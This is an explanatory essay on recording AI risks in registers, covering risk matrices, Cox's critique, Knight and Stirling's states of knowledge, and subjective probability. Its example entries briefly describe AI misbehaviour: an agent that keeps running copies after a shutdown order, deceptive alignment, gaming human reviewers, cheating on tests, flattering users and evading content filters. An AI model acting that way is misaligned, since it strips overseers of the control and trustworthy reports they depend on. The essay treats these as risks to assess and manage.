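# Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance in AI risk registers

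## What a risk register entry records

A risk register is an organisation's running record of what could go wrong in its work. It lists each possible harm, the person accountable for it, how serious it looks and what people are doing about it. Safety engineers keep a similar record called a hazard log. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) uses the definition from a British defence standard, which describes the log as a continually updated record of a system's hazards, the accidents they could lead to and the steps in between. In an earlier UK government edition of the procedure, the log also covers any accident that could conceivably happen, including those that nobody has yet experienced.

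Such a record gives everyone on a project the same safety information and lets a supervising committee track progress. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, keep a register for much the same reason, so that any employee can look up the current status of each risk.

Nearly every entry in a risk register contains two judgements, likelihood and severity. Likelihood is how probable the harm is, or how often it will occur. Severity is how bad it would be. Guide 51, published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and the basis for many product-safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. ISO 31000, a standard for managing organisations, defines risk more widely as the effect of uncertainty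 on objectives, including good effects. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, prefer Guide 51 for advanced AI because ISO 31000 centres on the organisation, and an AI system can harm people far outside it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, make the same choice on grounds of safety. The drawback of Guide 51 is that a harm whose probability nobody can state lacks one of the two parts of a risk, but the organisation still has to record it somewhere.

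Organisations often assess each risk twice. Inherent risk is the level before any protective measures, and residual risk is the level once they are in place. The difference is the reduction the measures are supposed to achieve. The risk owner is the person responsible for managing a particular risk. Campos and colleagues give this role to a senior manager. In their scheme, a separate executive, often called the chief risk officer, runs the process and challenges the owners but does not own any risks.

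### The fields proposed for frontier AI

Campos and colleagues suggest six fields for each entry, two of which use indicators. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable stand-in for the danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work.

| Field | What it holds | Does it presuppose a risk level? |
|---|---|---|
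| Risk owner | The person responsible for managing the risk | No |
| Risk level | Inherent and residual level for the developer's riskiest model | Yes, it is the level |
| KRIs | The stand-in measurements that staff track | No |
| Mitigation status and KCIs | The measures, their indicators and their effect on the risk level | Yes |
| KRI/KCI mapping | Which KCI must hold once a KRI reaches a given value, with the expected residual risk | Yes |
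| Action plan | Steps, deadlines, responsibilities and resources | No |

Half of the fields therefore depend on someone having estimated a level of risk. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must maintain a certain grade of security to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1%. Any two of the tolerated risk (1%), the KRI threshold (60%) and the KCI threshold (the grade of security) determine the third. Without the 1%, the developer could still require that grade of security at 60%, but nobody could work out whether it was too lax or stricter than necessary.

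Campos and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are hard to get. When severity is hard to measure, they let developers describe a harmful scenario in words, but the likelihood must still be a number. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They also concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that the required controls keep risk below the tolerated level. Their fields are best read as describing what a mature register would contain, and some will be hard to fill in for years.

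### How a five-by-five matrix works

Many organisations turn likelihood and severity into a single rating with a risk matrix, a grid with one judgement on each axis. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows the bands on the axes to be words ("remote", "catastrophic"), rough descriptions (once a year on one site, a single death) or numerical ranges. Each cell then carries a label, a score or a priority. In a common version both scales run from 1 to 5 and the score is their product:

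| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Colours usually indicate what to do about each score. According to JPT, a journal of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, green customarily means the risk is acceptable, yellow means monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red means it is unacceptable without mitigation. In AI, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts a score or a matrix as a way to express a risk estimate, alongside probability distributions and other formats, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

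An entry whose severity is clearly 5 but whose likelihood could be anything from 1 to 5 could score anywhere from 5, the same as a frequent nuisance, to 25, the highest score on the grid. The form has room for only one number, so an assessor who has to fill it in will probably choose a likelihood of 3, since people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, as Krisper (2021) reports in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. The register then shows a score of 15. Another entry with the same severity may also show 15 because somebody counted incidents for ten years and found the likelihood to be 3. The register doesn't show which likelihood was measured and which was guessed.

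Multiplying the ranks is doubtful even when the ranks are right. They form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but leaves the distances between steps undefined, so, as Krisper notes, their sums and products have no defined meaning. The choice of numerals can decide which entry comes first. With ranks 1 to 5, a harm of likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6, while a catastrophe of likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5. On a scale that doubles at each step (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), which Krisper also lists, the lesser harm scores 8 and the catastrophe 16. If the ranks start at 0, as in another scheme Krisper lists, every catastrophe in the lowest likelihood band scores 0.

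### Cox's critique

The best-known criticism of the method is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Cox examined the mathematics of the grid and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, and it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Users also have to interpret the categories, so two users may give opposite ratings to the same hazard.

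Krisper repeats an example from Cox that applies the risk matrix in an American military standard, MIL-STD-882C, to two fuel leaks. The first loses 1 ounce five times an hour, and the second loses 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably happen often enough for the top frequency category. The matrix rates the first leak a medium risk because an ounce counts as negligible, and the second a high risk because 10 pounds counts as marginal or even critical. But the first leak loses 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much as the second.

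The case assumes that damage is proportional to the weight of fuel released. If one large spill did harm that a steady drip does not, the matrix's ranking might be correct after all, but only by luck, because its categories don't reflect that difference.

Better-chosen categories reduce such errors but don't eliminate them. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 post on the blog Eight to Late, explains why. If severity and probability are plotted on axes from 0 to 1, all hazards with the same product of the two lie on a falling curve. The edges of the matrix's cells are vertical or horizontal, so the curve has to cut through cells, and hazards of equal risk end up in different ones.

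Cox set three modest conditions for how a grid should order risks. Every risk in a red cell must be greater than every risk in a green cell. As likelihood and severity rise steadily together, the colour must not jump from green to red without passing through an intermediate colour. Equal risks should get the same colour, at least for red and green. Together, these conditions require every cell in the lowest row and the leftmost column to be green, and rule out red cells in the next row and column. On a five-by-five grid that meets them, a harm of severity 5 is green at likelihood 1 and red at likelihood 5, so an assessor who cannot say which likelihood applies cannot say whether the harm is acceptable. This theorem assumes scales that begin at zero, so it may not apply to a matrix whose bands rise in tenfold steps from a minimum above zero.

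Cox calls risk matrices "worse than useless" for hazards whose severity rises as their frequency falls. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) sets out his argument. For example, suppose frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity, and each axis is split into low and high at 0.5. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales falls in the low-risk cell, although its risk (frequency times severity) is about 0.14, while a hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 falls in a medium cell with a risk of only 0.035. Every medium hazard that fits this relationship is a smaller risk than every low one, so the matrix ranks them less accurately than a coin toss would.

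Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether a risk matrix misranks hazards in practice, using twelve infections that a blood transfusion can transmit and mostly Canadian blood donor data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the matrix still put the real infections in the right order. For example, it rated Epstein-Barr virus, with a calculated risk of 90, as medium and TT virus, with 3, as low. The matrix was coarse, however, and its low band held risks a thousandfold apart. Misranking appeared only after the researchers added four artificial hazards that followed the same trend. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. Krisper would replace matrices with a system in which assessors enter ranges and probability distributions.

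The transfusion evidence favors Vatanpour and colleagues' position for hazards with a track record. They could catch the matrix's errors because they had the frequencies and could multiply. Nobody can run that check when the frequency is a guess. Given a range from 1 to 5, Krisper's method produces another very wide range, which reflects the uncertainty but doesn't help anybody decide what to do. A register that mixes frequent small failures with rare catastrophes also has the pattern on which Cox found that the matrix performs worst.

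### Three entries

Imagine that an AI developer's register contains the following three entries.

The filter entry concerns a content filter, software that screens users' requests or a model's answers and blocks what the developer has prohibited. The possible harm is that the filter misses a known kind of prohibited output, such as step-by-step help with card fraud. In an invented example, staff run 10,000 tests and the filter misses 20. The miss rate is 0.2%, so the developer should expect 2,000 misses in a million such requests. Allowing for chance variation in the tests, the plausible range is roughly 1,200 to 3,100 if the tests resemble real requests. If the unfiltered model would comply with every such request, the inherent figure is a million harmful answers and the residual figure is 2,000. People agree on what counts as a miss because the developer wrote the prohibition. All six fields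 can be filled in, and next month's tests will show whether the estimates were accurate.

The loss-of-control entry covers situations in which people can no longer steer, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an operator might order an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to shut down, but find copies still running on machines the operator cannot reach. Most people would give the extreme versions a severity of 5. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there are no relevant historical data from which to estimate this risk. Without an estimate of likelihood, the score could be anything from 5 to 25.

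The misaligned-goal entry covers an AI system pursuing an objective its developers did not intend. Developers shape a model's behaviour by rewarding some outputs over others in training, and the reward can fail to match what they want. If human reviewers assign the reward, a model may learn to produce work that looks right to them instead of learning to do the work well. For this entry, the severity is unknown as well as the likelihood. An unintended objective may waste an afternoon in a tool that schedules meetings, but it could do far more harm in an agent with full access to a company's servers. The entry could so score anything from 1 to 25 on the five-by-five grid.

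A misaligned goal is a possible cause and loss of control is a possible outcome, but either can occur without the other. A system with a misaligned goal may stay entirely under its operators' control, and people could lose control of a system with no such goal through a botched shutdown procedure or a theft. Published analyses do not always separate the two. Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie diagram, which places a critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The event is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. The causes include deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims while it pursues others, and the consequences include "AI pursues its own goals". This probably means that the goal comes first and the system can act on it freely once control is lost, but a register that copied both labels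 would list much the same thing twice. The six fields also have no place to record that a fix for one entry lowers the likelihood of another.

Touzet and colleagues also fill in a conventional form for a harm of this kind. Their example uses failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, an engineering method that rates a failure's severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect. They rate deceptive alignment as catastrophic in severity, extremely low in detectability and "low but non-zero" in occurrence. From these ratings they derive an extreme criticality score, which they take to justify a large investment in measuring the risk further. That may well be the right decision, but the occurrence rating contributes little to it. "Non-zero" rules out only that the harm is impossible, and "low" is not based on any count, whereas the same word in the filter entry would be based on 10,000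 tests.

Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy, distinguishes four states of knowledge by whether the likelihoods, the outcomes, both or neither are well understood. These three entries may not all belong in the same state, so it is unclear whether one form can serve them all.

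## Stirling's four states of knowledge and their origin in Knight

Stirling's four states grew out of a distinction that the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight wanted to explain why businesses earn profits at all. In the economic theory of his day, competition pushes the price of a product down to the cost of making it, including wages, rent and interest, so nothing should remain for the owner. Yet actual firms make profits and losses. Other economists had explained profit as the reward for taking risks, but Knight thought they were using the word "risk" for two different things.

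Knight borrowed an example from the champagne trade. Some bottles burst in the cellar, and an experienced producer knows roughly what share. If a bottle costs €10 to produce and 5% burst, the producer must charge about €10.53 for each surviving bottle to break even. Competitors can calculate and charge the same price, so the bursting brings nobody a profit. Knight treated it as a fixed cost, like labour or materials. Insurance also turns losses into a fixed cost when they are too rare to average out within one firm. Nobody can predict whether a particular building will burn this year, but an insurer with thousands of buildings can predict its total losses fairly well and charge each owner a share.

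A manufacturer considering enlarging a factory has no such figure. The manufacturer has to agree wages and the price of materials before knowing what the goods will sell for. Nobody can look up how often such decisions succeed, because each depends on circumstances too unusual to group with others. If the manufacturer judges the future better than competitors do, the goods sell for more than they cost, and the difference is profit. Knight wrote that measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all", so he called it "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the kind that people cannot measure.

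The boundary between risk and uncertainty is gradual. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the shape of a fair die, but an actuary has to count past fires, and a manufacturer facing a one-off decision can only estimate. Knight saw every gradation between the actuary's case and the manufacturer's, and he doubted that either extreme occurs in pure form. The filter entry, with its 10,000 tests, is close to the actuary's case, while loss of control, with no relevant historical data, is close to the manufacturer's.

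Knight also noticed that the manufacturer judges both how the venture will turn out and how far to trust that forecast. People act on their confidence as much as on the forecast. A person's forecasting record gives some guide to how much confidence they deserve, even when the events they forecast had little in common. A five-by-five matrix records the forecast but not how much confidence to place in it.

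One passage in Knight is an argument against using his distinction in a risk register at all. Knight argued that when someone takes a single decision entirely on its own merits, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, because they treat a guessed chance like any other. He thought sensible people rarely see a case as so isolated, except when a whole fortune or a life is at stake. An irreversible loss of control over AI looks like such an exception. If so, an executive who guessed its probability at 1% would act just as if someone had measured it.

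Knight was describing how one person decides, but a risk register also has to let other people check the decision. An auditor who finds a probability of 1% in the register needs to know whether it came from a careful count or a guess, because a guess is much more open to challenge.

### The second axis

Knight's manufacturer at least knows the possible outcomes. The goods will sell well or badly, and the difference can be measured in money. For completeness, Knight also mentioned events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them could hardly be called an error of judgement, but he made little use of the idea in setting out his distinction. Stirling gives such events their own category by adding a second axis.

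*Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) uses a matrix with knowledge of likelihoods on the vertical axis and knowledge of outcomes on the horizontal axis. Stirling uses "incertitude" as an umbrella term for the four combinations.

| | Outcomes well understood | Outcomes poorly understood or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihoods well understood** | Risk (in the narrow sense) | Ambiguity |
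| **Likelihoods poorly understood** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Risk in the narrow sense is the state in which people are confident about both the outcomes and their probabilities, so they can multiply the two and compare the results. In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 essay in *Nature*, Stirling gives road and airline safety statistics, familiar diseases and consumer products in normal use as examples. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, points out that even this state requires value judgements, because somebody still has to choose which options to compare, how much protection is enough and who should bear the remaining harm.

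Under uncertainty, people can name the outcomes but have no firm basis for their probabilities. This is Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty. Stirling does not dispute his Bayesian critics' point that an expert can always write down a probability, but he denies that the evidence singles out one that everybody ought to accept. He gives the example of committees that set standards for toxic substances, where he watched experts spend hours negotiating a single interpretation. He would have preferred them to record their different interpretations and the reasons for each. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, already does something similar by publishing its members' contrasting recommendations and explaining why they differ.

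Ambiguity is disagreement over what the outcomes are or which of them count as harm. Stirling's main example is the dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops. He argues that much of this dispute has little to do with how likely any agreed harm is. Some people worry about human health, and others about wild plants, local food cultures, small farmers' livelihoods or companies' control over seed.

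In a state of ignorance, neither the outcomes nor their probabilities are well understood, so something may happen that nobody had considered. Stirling's examples include the damage that some apparently harmless industrial chemicals did to the ozone layer. He also connects ignorance with the choice between technologies. Once a society commits to a keyboard layout or a type of nuclear reactor, the alternatives decline and a bad choice is hard to reverse. It is therefore useful to ask how reversible the commitment is and whether to keep several options going.

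Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up Scientific Incertitude*, a set of lecture slides, lists typical conditions and suitable methods for each state:

| State | Typical conditions | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Engineered parts, closed systems, frequent incidents, familiar settings | Aggregated probabilities, optimisation, decision trees, predictive models, structured expert forecasting |
| Uncertainty | Open and changing systems, rare events, human behaviour | Interval analysis, sensitivity testing, uncertainty factors, rules of thumb for decisions, rules on who must prove what |
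| Ambiguity | Contrasting impacts, differing perspectives, disputes over pros and cons | Scenarios, interactive modelling, mapping of viewpoints, public deliberation, democratic procedures |
| Ignorance | New agents or pathways, surprising conditions, wilful blinkers | Open-ended monitoring and research, flexibility, reversibility, diversity, resilience |

Interval analysis carries a range through a calculation instead of a single number. In sensitivity testing, an analyst changes one assumption at a time to see whether the answer changes. Most of the methods outside the risk row produce several answers, each with the assumptions it depends on. Stirling calls such advice "plural and conditional". For example, an assessor might report that the chance of loss of control is small if the monitoring software keeps working but large if the agent can switch it off.

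The rows are less distinct than the table suggests. Stirling puts scenarios under ambiguity in his slides, but recommends them for uncertainty in both his *Nature* essay and his bioscience article. An organisation that copied the table into its procedures as fixed prescriptions would be following it more strictly than Stirling does.

### Sixty-three energy studies

Stirling's main evidence that people treat other states as risk comes from energy. Generating electricity has external costs, which are harms to people other than the producer and the customer, such as illness from a power station's smoke. Stirling compares the results of 63 studies that put a price on these harms for different technologies. He chose the field because it is one of the most mature areas of quantitative risk assessment. Many of the studies reported tiny uncertainty ranges or none. But their results differed from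 one another by many orders of magnitude, and the ranges of results for the different technologies overlapped so much that they could support almost any ranking.

Stirling plots the results for eight sources of electricity, from coal to biomass, on a scale that spans a factor of a million, from 0.001 to 1,000 US cents per kilowatt-hour. A minister who wanted to favour one technology could probably find a peer-reviewed study that ranked it well and call the decision science-based.

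Some of the spread comes from differences between the plants studied. An old coal plant beside a city does more damage than a new one in open country, so accurate studies of different plants can disagree. Researchers also differ over whether to count climate damage and what price to put on a death. Stirling heads the chart "Ambiguity in Evidence", which fits these choices better than the differences between plants. Pooling all the results also gives a careless study as much weight as a careful one, although Stirling describes the conflicting studies as equally authoritative.

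The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the narrow range in a single study can mislead, but weaker evidence that nobody could ever rank the technologies. A government that asked about new plants on one site, with an agreed list of harms, might get a much narrower spread of results.

### Ozone and mad cow disease

In the ozone case, chemists regarded certain halogenated hydrocarbons, including the CFCs in spray cans, as inert and benign, and were late to recognise that these chemicals were interfering with the ozone layer. Stirling stresses that the problem was an unexpected mechanism, not just an underestimate of the probability or size of the damage. A risk register from the early years of CFCs would have had no ozone entry to score.

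He says much the same of spongiform encephalopathies, a group of fatal brain diseases that includes mad cow disease. The authorities were slow to accept that the disease could spread in new ways through animal breeding and the food chain. In both cases, according to Stirling, people outside formal risk assessment noticed the early warnings first. He concludes that assessors should consult a wider range of disciplines and people.

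Hindsight makes the argument look stronger than it is, because everyone now knows that these warnings were right. An organisation deciding how seriously to take the next outsider would also need to know how many warnings proved wrong. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in a collection of case studies about early warnings, draws on 34 cases, and the collection also examines 88 claimed false alarms. But the editors picked the cases for their lessons, so the numbers do not show what share of warnings prove correct. The ozone and cattle cases do establish that a formal assessment can miss a serious harm, however carefully it scores the harms on its list.

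Ignorance about ozone also ended at least eight years before scientists found the hole. By 1977, people could name the harm, but they could not say how likely or how large it was. In Stirling's terms, they had moved from ignorance to uncertainty. Johnson & Johnson acted despite that uncertainty and stopped using CFCs in its aerosols that year, according to the European Environment Agency.

### Disputes that outlast the event

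Stirling distinguishes ambiguity from uncertainty by pointing out that ambiguity can remain after the outcome has occurred. Suppose a laboratory confirms that pollen from a GM crop has fertilised plants in a neighbouring organic field. The probability of the event is now 1, but people may still judge it differently, and another laboratory test will not resolve their disagreement. The organic farmer may call it a serious harm because customers will go elsewhere, a toxicologist may see no harm because nobody will fall ill, and a campaigner may care mainly about who owns the patent on the seed.

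This also explains how people can understand likelihoods well but not outcomes. For example, they can know how often pollen drifts between fields and still disagree about whether the drift is harmful.

Economists often use "ambiguity" differently, to mean that probabilities are unknown, a usage that owes much to Daniel Ellsberg's work on bets with unknown odds. In an example from Knight, one man knows that an urn contains red and black balls but not how many of each, while another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. Many economists would say that the first man faces ambiguity, but Stirling would say that he faces uncertainty, because nobody disputes what counts as a red ball. There would be ambiguity in Stirling's sense if the men drew a dark brown ball and could not agree whether it counted as red.

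Stirling accepts that other writers use all four words in very different ways, and he considers the names secondary. The names matter more in a risk register, because an economist who reads "ambiguous" beside an entry may take it to mean that the probability is unclear and commission a better estimate, when the problem is that two departments define the harm differently.

### How much Arrow's theorem proves

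Stirling has a more formal argument that analysis cannot settle disputes over harm. He appeals to Nobel-winning work in rational choice theory, by which he means the impossibility theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose that two or more people each rank at least three options. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of such rankings into one consistent ranking for the group, and asked for three things:

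- If everybody ranks one option above another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how the individuals order those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails over everybody else's.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all three conditions for every possible set of rankings.

Majority voting is a simple example of the problem. Suppose three reviewers rank fraud, injury and loss of privacy from most to least serious. The first puts them in that order. The second ranks injury first, then privacy, then fraud. The third ranks privacy first, then fraud, then injury. Two of the three consider fraud worse than injury, two consider injury worse than privacy, and two consider privacy worse than fraud, so the majority's ranking is circular.

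Adding up points avoids circles but breaks the second condition. For example, suppose five reviewers each give 3 points to the worst harm, 2 to the next and 1 to the mildest. Three rank fraud above injury above privacy, and two rank injury above privacy above fraud. Injury leads with 12 points to fraud's 11. If the two reviewers then decide that fraud is worse than privacy, and change nothing else, fraud rises to 13 points and overtakes injury, although no reviewer has changed their mind about which of those two is worse. The same thing can happen in a register that averages its reviewers' rankings.

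Stirling is right that under ambiguity nothing guarantees a unique answer, but the theorem does not support his further claim that definitive science-based decisions are "a fundamental contradiction in terms". A method that isn't guaranteed to work in every case can still work in many, such as when all five reviewers rank injury first.

Arrow's rules also use only the order of the options and ignore how much worse one is than another. If reviewers agree to measure every harm in a common unit, such as years of healthy life lost, they can add up their figures and the theorem no longer applies. But somebody still has to choose the unit and decide whether a year of a child's life counts the same as a year of an adult's. Stirling asks similar questions about injury and illness, workers and citizens, and present and future generations. Measurement cannot answer these questions, and that is a stronger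 basis than Arrow's theorem for his claim that science alone cannot settle such disputes.

The theorem also takes the list of options as given, so it doesn't address the dispute over GM crops, where the parties disagree about what belongs on the list. It does allow a company to produce a consistent ranking if one executive makes the final decision on every entry, because the company then violates Arrow's third condition. That ranking can be as consistent as the executive's own, but people who disagree with the executive may still reject it.

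### The three entries in the matrix

AI is among the fast-changing technologies that Stirling mentions, but he developed his states mainly through chemicals, food and energy. Any placement of the three example entries is provisional. He also warns that the states usually occur together and that the matrix is an aid to thinking, with no claim to sort knowledge into separate kinds. Each entry in fact has something in every column:

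| Entry | Risk | Uncertainty | Ambiguity | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | The 0.2% miss rate on known requests | How soon users will find wording that defeats the filter | Whether a general account of how card fraud works counts as a miss | Prohibited content in a form that nobody has thought to test |
| Loss of control | How often a shutdown command fails in repeated drills | The chance that copies keep running beyond the operator's reach | Whether an hour without access counts as losing control | Ways of losing control that nobody has described |
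| Misaligned goal | How often a model cheats on one known test | Whether the cheating carries over to other work | Whether flattering users is an unintended goal or what the developer rewarded | Objectives that nobody has thought to look for |

The filter entry belongs mostly under risk, because the developer most needs the part that has been measured. Extreme versions of loss of control belong mostly under uncertainty, since people can describe the outcome and agree that it would be a disaster, but lack a probability for it. In milder versions, disagreement over what counts as losing control may matter more than the missing probability.

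The misaligned goal is harder to place. Its score could fall anywhere from 1 to 25, but an assessor is still in a state of uncertainty if they can list the possible outcomes, including the wasted afternoon and the sabotaged server, and lack only the probabilities. Ignorance covers the objectives and effects missing from that list. It probably makes up more of this entry than of the filter entry, because testers can check a model for a prohibited answer more easily than for an aim they have not imagined.

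The labels therefore fit individual judgements within an entry better than the entry as a whole. Labelling the whole loss-of-control entry "uncertainty", for example, would hide both the drill results, which are usable statistics, and the dispute over definitions.

### Can people game the classification?

Two competent people may also place the same judgement in different parts of the matrix. An engineer may trust the 0.2% because the sample was large, while a security researcher who expects attackers to adapt may give it little weight for next year. Stirling accepts this. He writes that the matrix describes how people regard a body of knowledge, and that this is "inherently subjective".

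One objection is that people will choose the state that suits them. A risk owner who expects an unacceptable score could declare the probability unknowable to escape a numerical limit. An opponent of the system could claim a state of ignorance and demand a ban. Companies could also use a category for uncertainty to defend their products. According to the European Environment Agency, makers of tobacco, leaded petrol, asbestos and other products defended them by "manufacturing doubt" from the uncertainties in the science.

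Stirling replies that single, definitive answers are the easiest to manipulate. Officials under pressure want one figure to justify a decision or deflect blame, so whoever sets that figure controls the decision. When advice sets out all the reasonable interpretations, anyone can see which one the decision-maker preferred. He concedes that plural advice is also open to pressure and claims only that it makes the pressure easier to see.

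Stirling's main example is a 2003 review of GM crops by a UK scientific panel of which he was a member. The panel set out the gaps in knowledge and its members' differing views, and neither endorsed nor rejected GM technology. Stirling recalls that supporters and critics worked together better because neither side had to lose. The panel's minutes also recorded covert attempts to damage his career, and he knows of no other UK science advisory committee whose minutes document such a thing. On another occasion, civil servants told him that ministers would have no use for the plural results he had produced with a technique called multicriteria mapping, but the minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them.

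These are one participant's recollections, with no comparison to a similar panel that gave a single answer. They make it plausible that open disagreement exposes pressure, but do not show that it generally does. Stirling is also defending a more demanding practice than applying a label. His panel had to publish its competing interpretations and the reasons for them, whereas a risk owner could write "uncertain" in a box and add nothing else.

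The tobacco and asbestos firms profited from doubt because regulators treated it as a reason to wait. Owners will likewise overuse the label "uncertainty" if it exempts their entries from a limit. They have much less to gain if the label obliges them to publish the rival estimates, with the assumptions behind each, and leaves the limit in force until someone else agrees to lift it.

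## Whether loss of control can be given a probability

Making risk owners publish rival estimates works only if they have estimates. One school of thought holds that they always do, because anyone who makes consistent decisions about an AI system already assigns a probability to losing control of it, even if they have never written it down.

### Probabilities from choices

In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by the bets they would accept. For example, a ticket might pay €100 if, at some point in the next year, the operators of a certain AI agent order it to shut down and cannot stop it within a day. If the company's head of safety would either buy or sell this ticket at €5, she is treating the probability of that event as 5%.

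Her prices also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose she would pay €10 for that ticket and €95 for another that pays €100 if the operators keep control. Exactly one of the two will pay, so she spends €105 to receive €100 and loses €5 whatever happens. If her two prices came to less than €100, somebody could buy both tickets from her, and she would again lose for certain. Similar arguments lead to the other basic rules of probability. So if nobody can exploit a person's bets in this way, that person's beliefs must follow these rules.

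In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage reached a similar result without betting prices. He listed conditions that a consistent person's preferences should meet, and proved that anyone whose preferences meet them acts as if they had given each event one probability and each outcome one value. *Aging and wisdom*, a paper on how decision making changes with age, describes the resulting theory, in which people multiply the value of each outcome by the probability they give it and choose the action with the highest total.

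One of Savage's conditions is the sure-thing principle. If two actions have the same result in some situation, that situation should not affect the choice between them. For example, if a power cut would stop an AI agent under either of two shutdown systems, the chance of a power cut is no reason to prefer one system to the other.

The theory also applies when probabilities are unknown. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty*, a neuroscience paper, explains that people can still assign probabilities when they do not know the odds, and that failing to do so makes their decisions inconsistent.

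A serious argument for putting a number on loss of control is that decisions about safeguards depend on how likely it is. Suppose a company can spend €2 million on a safeguard that would prevent a loss of €1 billion. On average, the safeguard is worth buying only if the probability of that loss is above 0.2%. If the company writes "unknown" in its register and declines the safeguard, it has still acted as if the probability were below 0.2%, and an auditor has no figure to question.

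The philosopher Dominic Roser applies similar reasoning to public policy, with climate change as his main example. According to the summary in Roeser (2017), *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, Roser argues that policymakers almost always have subjective probabilities (somebody's degrees of belief) or epistemic ones (how strongly the evidence supports a claim). Policymakers should use the best probabilities available, even if these are poorly founded. Roser concludes that the distinction between risk and uncertainty has no practical importance.

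Discarding a weak estimate loses information. An assessor may have weak but real grounds for thinking that operators are a hundred times more likely to lose control of an agent with administrator access than of one without it. Writing "unknown" for both would hide that difference. Roser's position is also compatible with caution, since according to Roeser he argues that people should follow precautionary intuitions even when they have probabilities.

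### Ellsberg's urn

Ramsey and Savage show that a consistent person assigns probabilities to events, but two consistent people can assign different probabilities to the same event. A head of safety may put the probability of loss of control at 5% and her deputy may put it at 40%, without either having to accept bets that are certain to lose. Shared evidence usually brings such estimates closer. After 10,000 tests of a content filter, the two would agree closely on its miss rate, even if they had expected very different rates. They have no comparable evidence on loss of control to bring their estimates together.

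Daniel Ellsberg challenged the theory even for a single person. His best-known example uses an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet pays €100 if the player draws a winning colour.

| Bet | Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
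| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, but no single set of probabilities can explain both choices. Preferring A to B implies that the probability of drawing black is below 1/3, and preferring D to C implies the same for yellow. The probability of drawing black or yellow would then be below 2/3, but it is exactly 2/3 because 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow.

The choices also break the sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, A and B both lose and C and D both win, so yellow should not affect either choice. Without yellow, each choice is between red and black.

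Such preferences can cost money. Suppose someone would pay €5 extra to have A instead of B, and another €5 to have D instead of C. A and D together guarantee exactly €100, because one of them must win. B and C together also guarantee exactly €100, so the person has paid €10 extra for the same return.

*Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a systematic review, cites evidence that people may keep avoiding unknown probabilities even after recognising that their choices are inconsistent. This weakens one defence of Savage, that such choices are a mistake people would correct once somebody explained it. It doesn't show that the choices are right, since people can also persist in mistakes.

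They do have a reason, though. The urn's contents guarantee A a one-in-three chance of winning, whereas B may be unable to win at all, and someone who has to justify a decision to a board may care about that difference. The €10 loss also depends on two unknowns that cancel out, because one fewer black ball means one more yellow. An AI register is unlikely to contain an entry that offsets loss of control so neatly.

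### Recording a range

An assessor can record a range instead of giving a single number or refusing to give any. For the urn, the probability of drawing a black ball is anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the known facts give no reason to prefer any value in that range.

A range also avoids Ramsey's trap. Ramsey assumed that the head of safety has one price at which she would either buy or sell. Suppose instead that she will buy the shutdown ticket for at most €2 and sell it for at least €30. If she applies matching limits to the opposite ticket, no set of trades can guarantee her a loss. Her prices correspond to a probability between 2% and 30%, and she declines to trade at any price in between.

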